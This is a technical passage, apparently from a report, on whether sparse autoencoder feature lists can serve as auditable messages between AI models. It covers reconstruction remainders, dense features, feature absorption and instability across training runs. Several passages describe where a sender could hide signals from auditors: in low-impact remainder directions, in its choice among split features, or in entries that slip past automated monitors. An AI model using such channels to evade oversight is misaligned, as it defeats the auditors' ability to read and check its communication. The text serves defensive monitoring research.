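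Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The SAEs were trained on the residual stream, the main vector that each layer reads and updates and the one a message would most likely contain. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random point, but some did far more. An auditor would have to worry about those cases, because an average is little help in judging whether a particular message arrived intact.

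The comparison with random points may have made the errors look stranger than they are. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-up studies that moved the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction, and the gap disappeared. A likely explanation is that differences between real activations are differences in content, while most random directions in a large space correspond to little that the model represents.

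On this reading, SAE errors are not uniquely harmful, but they could still change what a message means. An error that resembles the difference between two real activations could move a message about a hotel in Paris towards one about a hotel in Rome.

Some of the damage may also come from the decoder. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) repeated Gurnee's test on OpenLLaMA-3B and found that reconstructions changed predictions 2.99 times as much as random errors. Claflin then trained a small network to predict the remainder from the feature strengths. Adding its prediction to the reconstruction lowered the ratio to 2.1. Nearly all of the improvement came from the network's linear part, and adding a linear function of the strengths has the same effect as changing the decoder's directions. So the list already contained some of what the reconstruction had lost, and a better decoder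 could have recovered it without a longer message.

### How much of the remainder is predictable

If the remainder were noise, nobody could predict it from the activation. Engels and colleagues tested this on about 247,000 activations from two Gemma 2 models and one Llama 3.1 model, using published dictionaries. They fitted a linear map from activation to remainder on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest.

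The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the remainder, depending on the dictionary, and about half in typical cases. The size of the remainder was easier to predict, with a linear formula explaining 70–95% of its variance. Small and larger dictionaries reconstructed mostly the same tokens badly. The dictionaries therefore consistently missed particular regions of the activation space, which is strong evidence that the remainder has structure.

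"Predictable" here means predictable from the original activation, which the map needs as input and the receiver of a feature list does not have. So the receiver could not use the map to fill in what the list left out. Claflin's network differs because it works from the features.

Engels and colleagues then compared the linearly predictable part of the error with the rest, which they call nonlinear error. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active features had less total error but about the same nonlinear error. They suggest that larger dictionaries learn new features from the predictable part, and that the nonlinear part may not consist of missing features at all. If this trend holds, a message format with a fixed number of active features cannot eliminate the error just by enlarging the dictionary.

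Engels and colleagues also tried a better encoder, keeping the decoder fixed and using a slower search to choose the features for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

They also trained new SAEs on each part of the remainder of one Gemma dictionary. These explained about 46% of the variance in the predictable part and 41% in the nonlinear part. In an automated test of whether a label predicts when its feature is active, features from the predictable part scored about 5 percentage points higher than those from the nonlinear part. This suggests that a second dictionary could turn some of the remainder into readable entries, but the message would be longer and there would be a new remainder.

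Both parts affected the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. An auditor therefore cannot assume the nonlinear error is harmless just because it is harder to interpret.

### What newer dictionaries have changed

Gurnee's dictionaries and those that Engels and colleagues studied date from 2024 or earlier. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models. It covers every layer of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and its largest single-layer dictionaries have about a million features.

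The most relevant change is that McDougall and colleagues gave a few of their dictionaries a short second phase of training, which penalised changes in the language model's predictions as well as reconstruction error. This targets the weakness Gurnee identified, because the dictionary is now penalised when a small error disrupts the predictions.

The basic trade-off remains, as McDougall and colleagues still get better reconstructions from longer lists and larger dictionaries. They also found that dictionaries trained on the residual stream explained a similar share of variance to those trained on the outputs of individual components, but consistently increased the loss more. Variance explained is therefore not enough to measure the damage, which is greater in the residual stream, where a message would probably come from. Their open problems include measuring how much SAEs miss and how much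 this matters in practice.

Other recent dictionaries show an even clearer difference between variance explained and loss recovered. *ReSAE* (2026) removes the part of each layer's activations that a linear formula can predict from earlier layers, then trains a dictionary on what is left. These dictionaries explain less variance than ordinary ones, but they recover the model's loss better when reconstructions replace the activations at several layers at once.

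*ScopeSAE* (2026) found that leaving out the remainder even improved predictions. The language model had a lower loss with the reconstruction than with the original activation. The method concentrates on the parts of an activation that matter for predicting the next token, and the remainder was at right angles to the prediction gradient, the direction in which a small change would affect the loss most. *ScopeSAE* also split the remainder into a part along this gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and traced the improvement to removing the perpendicular part.

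This is evidence that not every remainder contains something the model needs. It is weaker evidence that the remainder is safe to send. A direction that has little effect on ordinary predictions can still hold information, and it would be a good place to hide a signal, because a receiver trained to read it could do so without visibly changing the text it produces. Dropping such a remainder seems to do little harm to predictions, though, which is useful to know if the designers have to choose whether to send it.

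### Features that are active almost everywhere

The theory behind SAEs assumes that each concept appears in only a few activations. In practice, some features, called dense features, are active on 10–50% of all tokens. They are awkward in an audit log because they appear in many messages, usually without a clear label.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features are just a fault in SAE training. From the activations of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the directions spanned by the dense features of an existing dictionary, then trained a new SAE on the result. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. The density therefore seems to come from the language model.

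Dense features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because strengths in a standard SAE cannot be negative and it takes two features to describe a quantity that can be positive or negative. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this for an SAE encoding a single number. The best solution uses one feature if the number is usually zero and two opposite features if it usually isn't. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative strengths. A message format could also allow them, so that the auditor would see one entry that can be positive or negative instead of two apparently unrelated entries.

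Sun and colleagues identified what several kinds of dense feature do. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others, near the end of the network, promote tokens that begin with a certain letter. A third group lies mostly in directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. Deleting some of these directions changed how spread out the model's predictions were, which suggests that the model uses them to adjust its confidence. Information about the sender's confidence could well be useful to a receiver, but a labeller who looked only at the passages where such a feature is active would have trouble working out what it does.

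The hardest case for a fixed label is a group of features that seems to track whichever topic is current. In one text, a pair of opposite features switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer; in another, it switched between healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along 11 such pairs and asked a second model which side each continuation resembled. The second model called 2–5% of the continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, and 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. A sender and receiver with the same context could make sense of such a feature, but an auditor with only the label could not.

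These results cover less than half of the dense features that Sun and colleagues found, mostly in one model. The researchers suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of ordinary features.

Developers can also train dense features away. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty that eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. The resulting log is tidier, but the experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that the underlying directions stay in the activation. If so, their content must either spread over features with narrower labels or fall into the remainder. Neither is obviously better for an auditor than an entry labeled "unknown, nearly always active".

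### Sending the dense part separately

Another option is to represent this material separately from the sparse list. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues added a second path alongside the dictionary for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. This path compresses the activation to 24 numbers and expands them again, so the SAE has to reconstruct only what the path does not capture. With this addition, the number of dense features fell by up to 84%, and the other features became better indicators of particular concepts at the same list length.

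The small component was essential to the model. When Deng, Jin and colleagues removed it, the next-token loss rose 7.5-fold. Removing the 24 directions along which activations vary most raised the loss only 2.8-fold, even though the component lay almost entirely within them. Two removals that look almost identical geometrically can evidently have very different effects, which is another reason to be cautious about scores based on distance.

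Removing the component might push the activation so far from normal that later layers stop working properly, so a large rise in loss does not by itself show that the component carries information. A second test gives better evidence that it carries information a receiver could use. Deng, Jin and colleagues could tell which subject an exam question came from 98.7% of the time with the component in place, but no better than chance without it.

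The activations at this layer have 2,304 dimensions, so 24 numbers are about 1% as many. At 16 bits each, they would take 384 bits per position, compared with 452 for the whole feature list in the running example. Sending them would therefore nearly double the message without adding any labels. They would still have the advantage of being smaller than a full remainder. Auditors could train probes, simple classifiers that each detect one property from activations, to check what information the 24 numbers contain, and the system could round them heavily.

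Leaving the component in the sparse list also has a drawback, because Deng, Jin and colleagues found that ordinary dictionaries spread it redundantly across many features. Removing the 787 features most closely aligned with it raised the loss only 2.9-fold. Removing 2,048 features aligned with the subject of the questions barely changed the classification of subjects. An auditor who saw no features labelled "chemistry" could not safely conclude that the message contained nothing about chemistry.

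This experiment shows how much would be missing from the log if designers sent the dense component alongside the feature list and treated it as background. It does not measure what an ordinary SAE leaves out, because ordinary SAEs encode much of the dense component, though inefficiently.

### Equal errors, different losses

The size of the remainder does not show what information is missing. In the toy message, the sender's activation was (3, 4, 0.2), and the list "hotel in Paris" decoded to (3, 4, 0). Another dictionary might reconstruct the same activation as (2.8, 4, 0.2). Both remainders have length 0.2, so both reconstructions get the same score, even though the first loses all of "urgent" and the second only slightly weakens "Paris".

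Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves more generally that two sets of reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active features, while each preserves a property that the other damages. He measures the damage by fitting one linear probe to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, and comparing their predictions. He then trains SAEs with a penalty for differences between these predictions, so that the dictionary keeps more properties readable without having to reduce its total error.

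On GPT-2 small, he trained three pairs of dictionaries, each with 16,384 features and about 32 active per token. The dictionaries in each pair differed only in the added penalty, which reduced the disagreement between probes by 10.6–11.4% while changing the reconstruction error by less than a third of a percent. Of a large set of random target properties, 67–69% were noticeably easier to read with the penalized dictionaries, but 9–10% were easier to read with the ordinary ones.

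Better probe results did not always come with better model behaviour. With the new dictionaries, GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text were slightly closer to the original model's, but its accuracy at choosing which of two names completes a sentence was 0.9–2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary dictionaries. Deshpande explains that a probe adapts to the reconstruction, whereas the later layers of a frozen model do not. For the same reason, a receiver trained on decoded messages might use information that a frozen receiver would miss, so designers should test the kind of receiver they intend to use.

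The auditor, unlike the receiver, reads the list rather than the vector. Deshpande compared two dictionaries for another small model, Pythia-160M, using probes limited to five features each on 60 families of concepts. The probes did very slightly worse with the new dictionary than with the ordinary one. This is only one pair, but it suggests that making a property easier to recover from the whole message does not necessarily make it easier to find among a few labelled entries.

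Designers could also choose which properties to protect. In an experiment on artificial data, Deshpande specified in advance, for training, which group of properties mattered. Distortion of new combinations of those properties fell by 25%, with no sign of a worse reconstruction. A safety team might use this to keep evidence of, say, deception or requests for access in the list, if it could specify those properties well enough to train on them. It would then not have to rely on an overall score to guarantee that the evidence survived. But the GPT-2 results come from one layer of a small model, and protecting a property would be harder in a real message than in artificial data.

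### Missing content or a correction?

When adding the remainder back improves a model's predictions, the remainder may have been correcting a mistake by the SAE rather than supplying important content. With k = 2, the toy encoder counted the hotel twice and the decoder produced (3, 8, 0), leaving a remainder of (0, −4, 0.2). Restoring this remainder would help the receiver a lot, but almost all of it cancels the second count of the hotel. The "urgent" component makes up 0.25% of the remainder's squared length. A better decoder could make the correction from the list alone, because the two scores determine the first two numbers of the activation.

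The loss measurements of Engels and colleagues and Gurnee's test call for caution because neither separates content that the list lacks from repairs to content that the list describes badly. The evidence for missing content comes instead from dictionaries trained on the remainder, which yield features of their own, and from McDougall and colleagues, who take it as established that smaller dictionaries completely miss some features that larger ones capture. Those missed features are part of the model's normal activations, so a receiver that is a copy of the sender should be able to use at least some of them.

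The case is weaker for a receiver from another model family, because all the measurements use either the sender's own later layers or a probe. A different model might make no use of the remainder, or might come to depend on it after training. The measurements are a good reason to drop the remainder by default and to ask for evidence before sending it, but we can't predict from them what any particular receiver would do.

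These measurements don't make it likely that models already hide messages in the remainder, since the frozen models were under no pressure to do so. The structure has more ordinary explanations. A model that predicts text must track its position and the current topic, and a dictionary that allows only a few entries per token will represent some of that badly.

A test for hidden messages would need a sender and a receiver trained together with the dictionary in place. Researchers could collect pairs of messages with the same or nearly the same feature list, swap their remainders and see whether the receiver's actions followed the remainder or the list. If the actions followed the remainder, the receiver would be using information that the log did not contain. To call that information a message, researchers would also need to show that the sender had learned to vary the remainder according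 to what it had to communicate.

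## Measurements: whether a feature keeps one meaning

Even if a system drops the remainder, the auditor still depends on the labels, so each dictionary entry needs a fixed meaning. "Animal" should be on the list whenever the message is about an animal, and only then. Researchers have tested both requirements on frozen language models, though not on messages between models, and have found that entries are systematically missing in some cases where they should appear.

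### When a sparse code has only one answer

Mathematicians studied sparse codes for images and sound long before anyone applied them to language models. The basic uniqueness result is that, for a known dictionary, every vector has at most one list of k features if no 2k directions in the dictionary can cancel out. If two different lists decoded to the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k features that adds up to zero, which the condition rules out.

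The toy dictionary passes this test for k = 1, because no two of its directions are parallel. It fails for k = 2, because "hotel in Paris" is 0.6 times "Paris" plus 0.8 times "hotel".

In a large space the test is easy to pass. Almost any 32 directions in 4,096 dimensions are independent, so lists of 16 features would be unique if they reproduced activations exactly. In practice there is always a remainder, and several lists may come about equally close. To rule that out, the directions also need to be well separated. A standard condition uses μ, the largest overlap between any two directions:

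k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

For 16 features, μ has to be below 1/31, or about 0.03. If the 32,768 directions in the running example were random, two of them would typically overlap by less than 0.02, but the largest overlap among the half a billion pairs would be about 0.09. The condition would then guarantee a unique code only for lists of up to five features. For a learned dictionary with dozens of entries for nearly the same thing, the limit would be even lower. Codes are often unique for much longer lists, but an auditor can't assume that they are.

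It is harder to show that the dictionary itself is unique. Suppose every activation is an exact combination of at most k directions, the directions pass the cancellation test, and the data include enough examples of every possible combination. Then only one dictionary fits the data, apart from the order and scaling of its entries.

SAEs trained on language models don't meet these conditions. Their reconstructions are approximate, and some combinations of features never occur in the data. For example, no text is about a dog without also being about an animal. Training may also miss the best dictionary, even if there is one. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the training objective has many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve.

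*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually learn the same features as one trained on all of it. But the proof assumes that a single best set of features exists and that training finds it, and both assumptions are in doubt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against assuming that an SAE reveals a unique feature basis.

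### Splitting and combining

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a broad feature often divides into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that might become separate features for commas, periods and question marks. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one public dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L".

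Probes limited to a few features can detect splits. If a probe for "starts with L" improves noticeably when it can use two features instead of one, the concept has probably split between them. A clean split like this is mostly an inconvenience for an auditor. The sender can hide a few bits in its choice among similar entries, but someone searching the log for words starting with "L" just has to look for two entries.

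Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries only divide the same content more finely. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from the larger dictionaries to the smaller ones. If the reconstruction error fell, the added feature had supplied something the smaller dictionary lacked, and if the error rose, it had duplicated content already there.

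Features that pointed in a new direction (a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every existing entry) tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new by this measure compared with the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary, which had no entry for the phrase, reconstructed activations noticeably worse wherever that feature was active.

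An entry in a large dictionary can combine several more basic features. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with one entry for each color and each shape uses two entries to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with one entry for each of the nine combinations uses only one. Training for sparsity therefore favors the combinations. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It approximated each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic ones and explained 55% of the variance. The feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital "E".

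The size of the dictionary therefore affects how the log describes a message. The same activation might appear as two entries, "blue" and "square", under one dictionary and as a single entry, "blue square", under another. Both descriptions are accurate, but a search for the entry "blue" would find only the first. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size gives a complete list of basic features, and that users should choose a size to suit their task.

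### Why a general feature goes missing

Splitting becomes a bigger problem when the general feature remains but doesn't fire on some examples it should cover. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions a and d, each of length 1. If we ignore everything else in the text, the activation is a for a cat or a horse and a + d for a dog.

Suppose a model represents "animal" with the direction a and adds the direction d when the animal is a dog. A dictionary with the entries a and d needs both of them for every dog. A dictionary with the entries a and a + d reproduces the same activations exactly but needs only one entry per dog, so it is sparser and training favors it. Its "dog" entry now includes "animal", and its "animal" entry is inactive on every dog, an effect called feature absorption.

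Absorption is possible because the data lacks one of the combinations the uniqueness theorem requires, a dog that is not an animal. The activation for such a dog would be d, which the sparser dictionary could reproduce only by giving "animal" a negative strength, and standard SAEs don't allow negative strengths.

Chanin and colleagues prove that training can lead there gradually. They describe the degree of absorption with a number δ between 0 and 1, and consider an SAE with these settings:

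| Entry | Score for activation x | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | (a − δd) · x | a |
| Dog | d · x | d + δa |

For a dog, x = a + d, and the strengths are 1 − δ for "animal" and 1 for "dog". The decoder produces

(1 − δ)a + (d + δa) = a + d

so the reconstruction is exact for every value of δ. The total strength is 2 − δ. If a share p of the inputs are about dogs and a share q are about other animals, the average total strength is

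p(2 − δ) + q

which falls steadily as δ rises. An SAE that penalizes total strength can therefore keep lowering its loss until δ reaches 1 and "animal" is silent on dogs. With 5% dogs and 20% other animals, the average falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

In this proof, the "dog" direction grows longer as it absorbs "animal". Directions are usually required to have length 1. Under that rule, the fully absorbed "dog" entry has a strength of about 1.41, which is still less than the combined strength of 2 for two separate entries.

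Top-k SAEs do not penalize activation strength, but absorption still frees a place among the k active features, which the encoder can use for another feature that reduces reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in top-k SAEs too.

They also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one, as the proof predicts.

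Absorption was only partial when the general feature's strength varied between inputs. On an input that contained both features at full strength, the general entry had a strength of 0.22 instead of 1. In a message format, coarse rounding would turn 0.22 into zero and make the absorption complete.

Sparsity can also remove the specific entries instead of the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study families such as "fruit" with the members "apple", "banana" and "pear". They calculate when it is cheaper to describe several active members with one shared family direction. The boundary is

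λ = α²k / (k − 1)

where λ is the penalty for each entry on the list, k is the number of active members and α is the size of the detail that sets each member apart. The formula amounts to a comparison of costs. Listing every member costs λk, and listing only the family costs λ plus an error of α²k.

Above this boundary, an auditor would read "fruit", and the information about which fruit would be left in the remainder. The formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. Those settings resemble the formula's assumptions, so it is unclear how well the formula would predict behavior in a language model.

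### Absorption in language models

To find gaps in a feature's coverage, researchers need a concept they can label correctly. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They trained a probe for each letter on Gemma-2-2B's activations, then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe.

In one dictionary, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with "s" but not on "short", where feature 1085 was active instead. Feature 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for "S", about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it was about five times as strong on "short" as feature 6510 was on other "s" words, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

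To check whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues deleted feature 1085 while the model was identifying the first letter of "short". This changed the model's answer far more than deleting any other feature. After they removed the part of the feature that pointed along the probe's direction, deleting the rest no longer had a significant effect. The information about the letter "S" was therefore in an entry that an auditor would label "short".

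Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and no SAE's features identified first letters as well as the probes did. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with shorter lists of active features. The reported count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature was completely inactive and one other feature clearly took over.

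The same mechanism applies to any general concept with common special cases, including concepts that matter more in an audit than first letters. For example, an auditor might watch for an entry labeled "request for login details", but that entry could stay inactive whenever a more specific entry for one company's access keys was active. A person reading the whole list would probably still notice the request. An automated monitor that checks only the general entry's index would miss it, and even a person would struggle if the specific entry's label did not imply the general concept, as "short" does not suggest "starts with S" to most readers.

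More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and those trained on less data often had less absorption than the 500-million-token reference.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired the features of the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by comparing encoder rows and once by comparing decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this measure, 42% of features were shared. For a dictionary with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

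Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were hard to interpret, but some had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it was active. A dictionary can therefore lack a useful feature just because of the SAE's starting weights.

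A larger study found that features reappeared more consistently, though it used a looser test. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. They compared only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. A feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

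Removing unstable features from the reconstructions damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Labels for unstable features more often described surface details such as word fragments, while labels for stable features more often described phrases and broader meanings.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that although individual unstable features rarely reappeared, together they covered much the same part of the activation space in each run. They reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 features that pointed in general directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The uniqueness test explains the difference. Any three directions in a plane can cancel, so different runs can recover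 the same plane but represent it with different entries. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all instability in language models has this cause.

Two features with the same direction may not mean the same thing. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that features from two dictionaries can have the same direction but never be active on the same input, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. In the milder case of absorption, "animal" has the direction a in both dictionaries above but is active on dogs in only one.

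Suvorikova and colleagues also measured which features account for the differences between runs. They ranked features by their average squared strength in GPT-2, Pythia-160M and a small model trained on children's stories. The strongest features, which made up half of the total squared strength, accounted for 16–29% of the mismatch between runs, while the weakest, which made up a tenth, accounted for 28–40%. If this carries over to messages, separately trained dictionaries would describe the main content similarly but differ on rare or faint details.

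Whether matched features would get the same labels is still an open question. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effects of removing each of two matched features, and leaves this question for future work.

### Whether features respond to new examples

Labels come from passages where a feature was active, so they do not show where it should have been active but wasn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for these misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages on which the feature was active and asked for ten new ones with the same property. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it is active.

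In a dictionary with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features did well on new passages, but some with high-scoring labels did not. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

The new passages might have been bad examples, so human annotators judged 62 that had failed to activate a feature. They rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the original passages, compared with 83% of genuine examples, so most of the failures seem to be caused by the features rather than the passages.

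Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages may be too high because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that needed a long context. They excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionary for these reasons.

An auditor would do worse than this test suggests, since an auditor reading a log has only the feature's label. Tian and colleagues left the labels out of their instructions because, in early trials, adding them made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. They think the labels were sometimes too general. An auditor relying on such labels would expect the entry in even more places where it does not appear.

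A high score on a label test is also weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The SAEs' features could still get high label scores, but very few reappeared from one run to the next.

Some features may not suit a short label. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, checked which tokens each feature makes a model more likely to produce. In two Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as different forms of the word "trust". That share depends on the study's thresholds, and a feature that fails this test might represent a broader theme or affect what the model attends to.

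### Training better dictionaries

The best-known attempt to prevent absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. Its features are in a fixed order, and training requires the first few hundred or thousand to reconstruct the activation on their own. The same requirement applies to successively larger groups that include them, up to the full dictionary. General features tend to come early because a small group has too few entries to cover many special cases.

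The animal example shows why this should help. Suppose the smallest group contains "animal" but not "dog". For a dog, the activation is a + d. If "animal" is active, the smallest group misses only d, and the squared error is 1. If "animal" is inactive, the group misses both parts, and the error is 2. Absorption still saves an entry in the full dictionary, but it now increases the smallest group's error.

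This protects a general feature only if it belongs to a smaller group than its special cases, because two features in the same group can still absorb each other. The smallest groups are also narrow dictionaries, and Suvorikova and colleagues cite earlier work showing that correlated features distort narrow dictionaries. Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs also fell as they grew, so preventing absorption does not seem enough to make labels reliable at large sizes.

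Other training choices make dictionaries more consistent between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Nested top-k | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
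| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The older SAEs with a penalty on total strength are by far the most consistent, though they reconstruct activations less well. Paulo and Belrose also found them more consistent than top-k SAEs. But Tian and colleagues found that these SAEs' features had the lowest sensitivity of any tested on Gemma 2 2B, and among the lowest on Pythia-160M. An SAE can evidently learn the same features each time it is trained, even if those features aren't active where their labels suggest.

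Training on more data makes features more consistent, up to a point. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. The share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was nearly as good with 5 million. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% and stayed there even with 10 billion tokens.

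Another way to get a consistent dictionary is to build it from several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. The new dictionary consisted mostly of stable features and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the SAE's weights, aiming for similar gains within a single run.

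### What a frozen dictionary fixes

A message format avoids most of the disagreement between seeds if the sender, receiver and auditor all use one published dictionary. Freezing the encoder and decoder keeps index 4 assigned to the same direction in every message. Later changes to the models can still make the dictionary out of date, and two different models may not be able to share one.

Freezing the dictionary does not remove absorption or make the labels more precise. If the "animal" feature fails to activate on dogs when the developers publish the dictionary, it will fail to activate on them in every log.

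When designers choose a dictionary that will never change, sensitivity matters more than consistency between seeds. Smaller dictionaries look better on all the measures here, with less absorption, higher sensitivity and more features in common between runs. Longer lists also reduce absorption and raise sensitivity, but they make runs less consistent, which is acceptable for a format that needs only one run. But a smaller dictionary lacks entries for some content, and a longer list has more covert capacity.

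The gaps in a frozen dictionary also don't change, so auditors can look for them once and record them beside the labels. Chanin and colleagues suggest that differences between the encoder and decoder could help detect absorption. In the derivation, the score for "animal" subtracts some of "dog", while the direction of "dog" includes some of "animal". In a real dictionary the signs are weaker. The direction for "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with "starts with S", but random directions in a space of that size typically overlap by about 0.02, so the similarity might still stand out. The published table could also give each entry's sensitivity and how often it reappears in other training runs.

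Auditors can also run probes on the decoded vector. In the example, both dictionaries decode a dog to a + d, so a probe for "animal" would detect it even where the "animal" entry is inactive. For concepts that auditors already know they care about, such as requests for login details, a probe would therefore be safer than waiting for one entry to appear. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, while a list of labels might alert an auditor to something nobody had thought to look for.

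## Experiments: sending sparse features between models

A dictionary describes the activations of one model. A different model may store the same concepts along different directions, so it cannot use the first model's entries directly.

In the toy dictionary, "Paris", "hotel" and "urgent" lie along the first, second and third axes. Suppose a second model has the same concepts but puts "hotel" on the first axis, "urgent" on the second and "Paris" on the third. The sender writes "hotel in Paris" at strength 5, and the decoder produces (3, 4, 0). In the second model, that vector means "hotel" at strength 3 and "urgent" at strength 4, with nothing about Paris, yet the log would look normal.

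### Translating between models

Mismatches like this occur even between two training runs of the same architecture. In the experiment behind the forum post *Features of SAEs are universal*, about 98% of the features in one run's dictionary seemed to have a counterpart in the other's. But when one run's SAE encoded the other run's activations, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation.

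A rotation fixed this. The Procrustes method takes pairs of matching vectors, such as two models' activations for the same text, and finds the rotation that best lines them up. After the rotation, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance in the activations of Pythia, a small language model, without retraining. In the toy example, a rotation would move each concept to its new axis, so the message would arrive intact.

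Models from different families align less closely. The post *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* fitted a general linear map from Qwen2.5-7B to the larger Gemma-3-27B, using activations averaged over each of 1,000 sentences. On held-out sentences, the mapped vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.868 with Gemma's actual vectors. This leaves about a quarter of the squared length unexplained (1 − 0.868² ≈ 0.25), and the averaging hides differences between tokens that a message would need to preserve.

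A translator can fit its target vectors more closely and still lead to lower accuracy. Peng and colleagues compared a rotation with a general linear map as translators between agents running Qwen3-4B. The linear map matched individual vectors better but distorted the distances between them. Average accuracy was 82.4% with the rotation and 74.9% with the linear map, and the gap was especially large on coding tasks.

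Both kinds of map are convenient for an auditor. If M is the map, and a message is a sum of strengths z times directions d, then

M(z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …) = z₁(Md₁) + z₂(Md₂) + …

so each dictionary entry has one fixed direction in the receiver, whatever else is on the list. A nonlinear map does not have this property. The effect of "hotel" could depend on which other entries came with it, and a label for a single entry would tell an auditor less.

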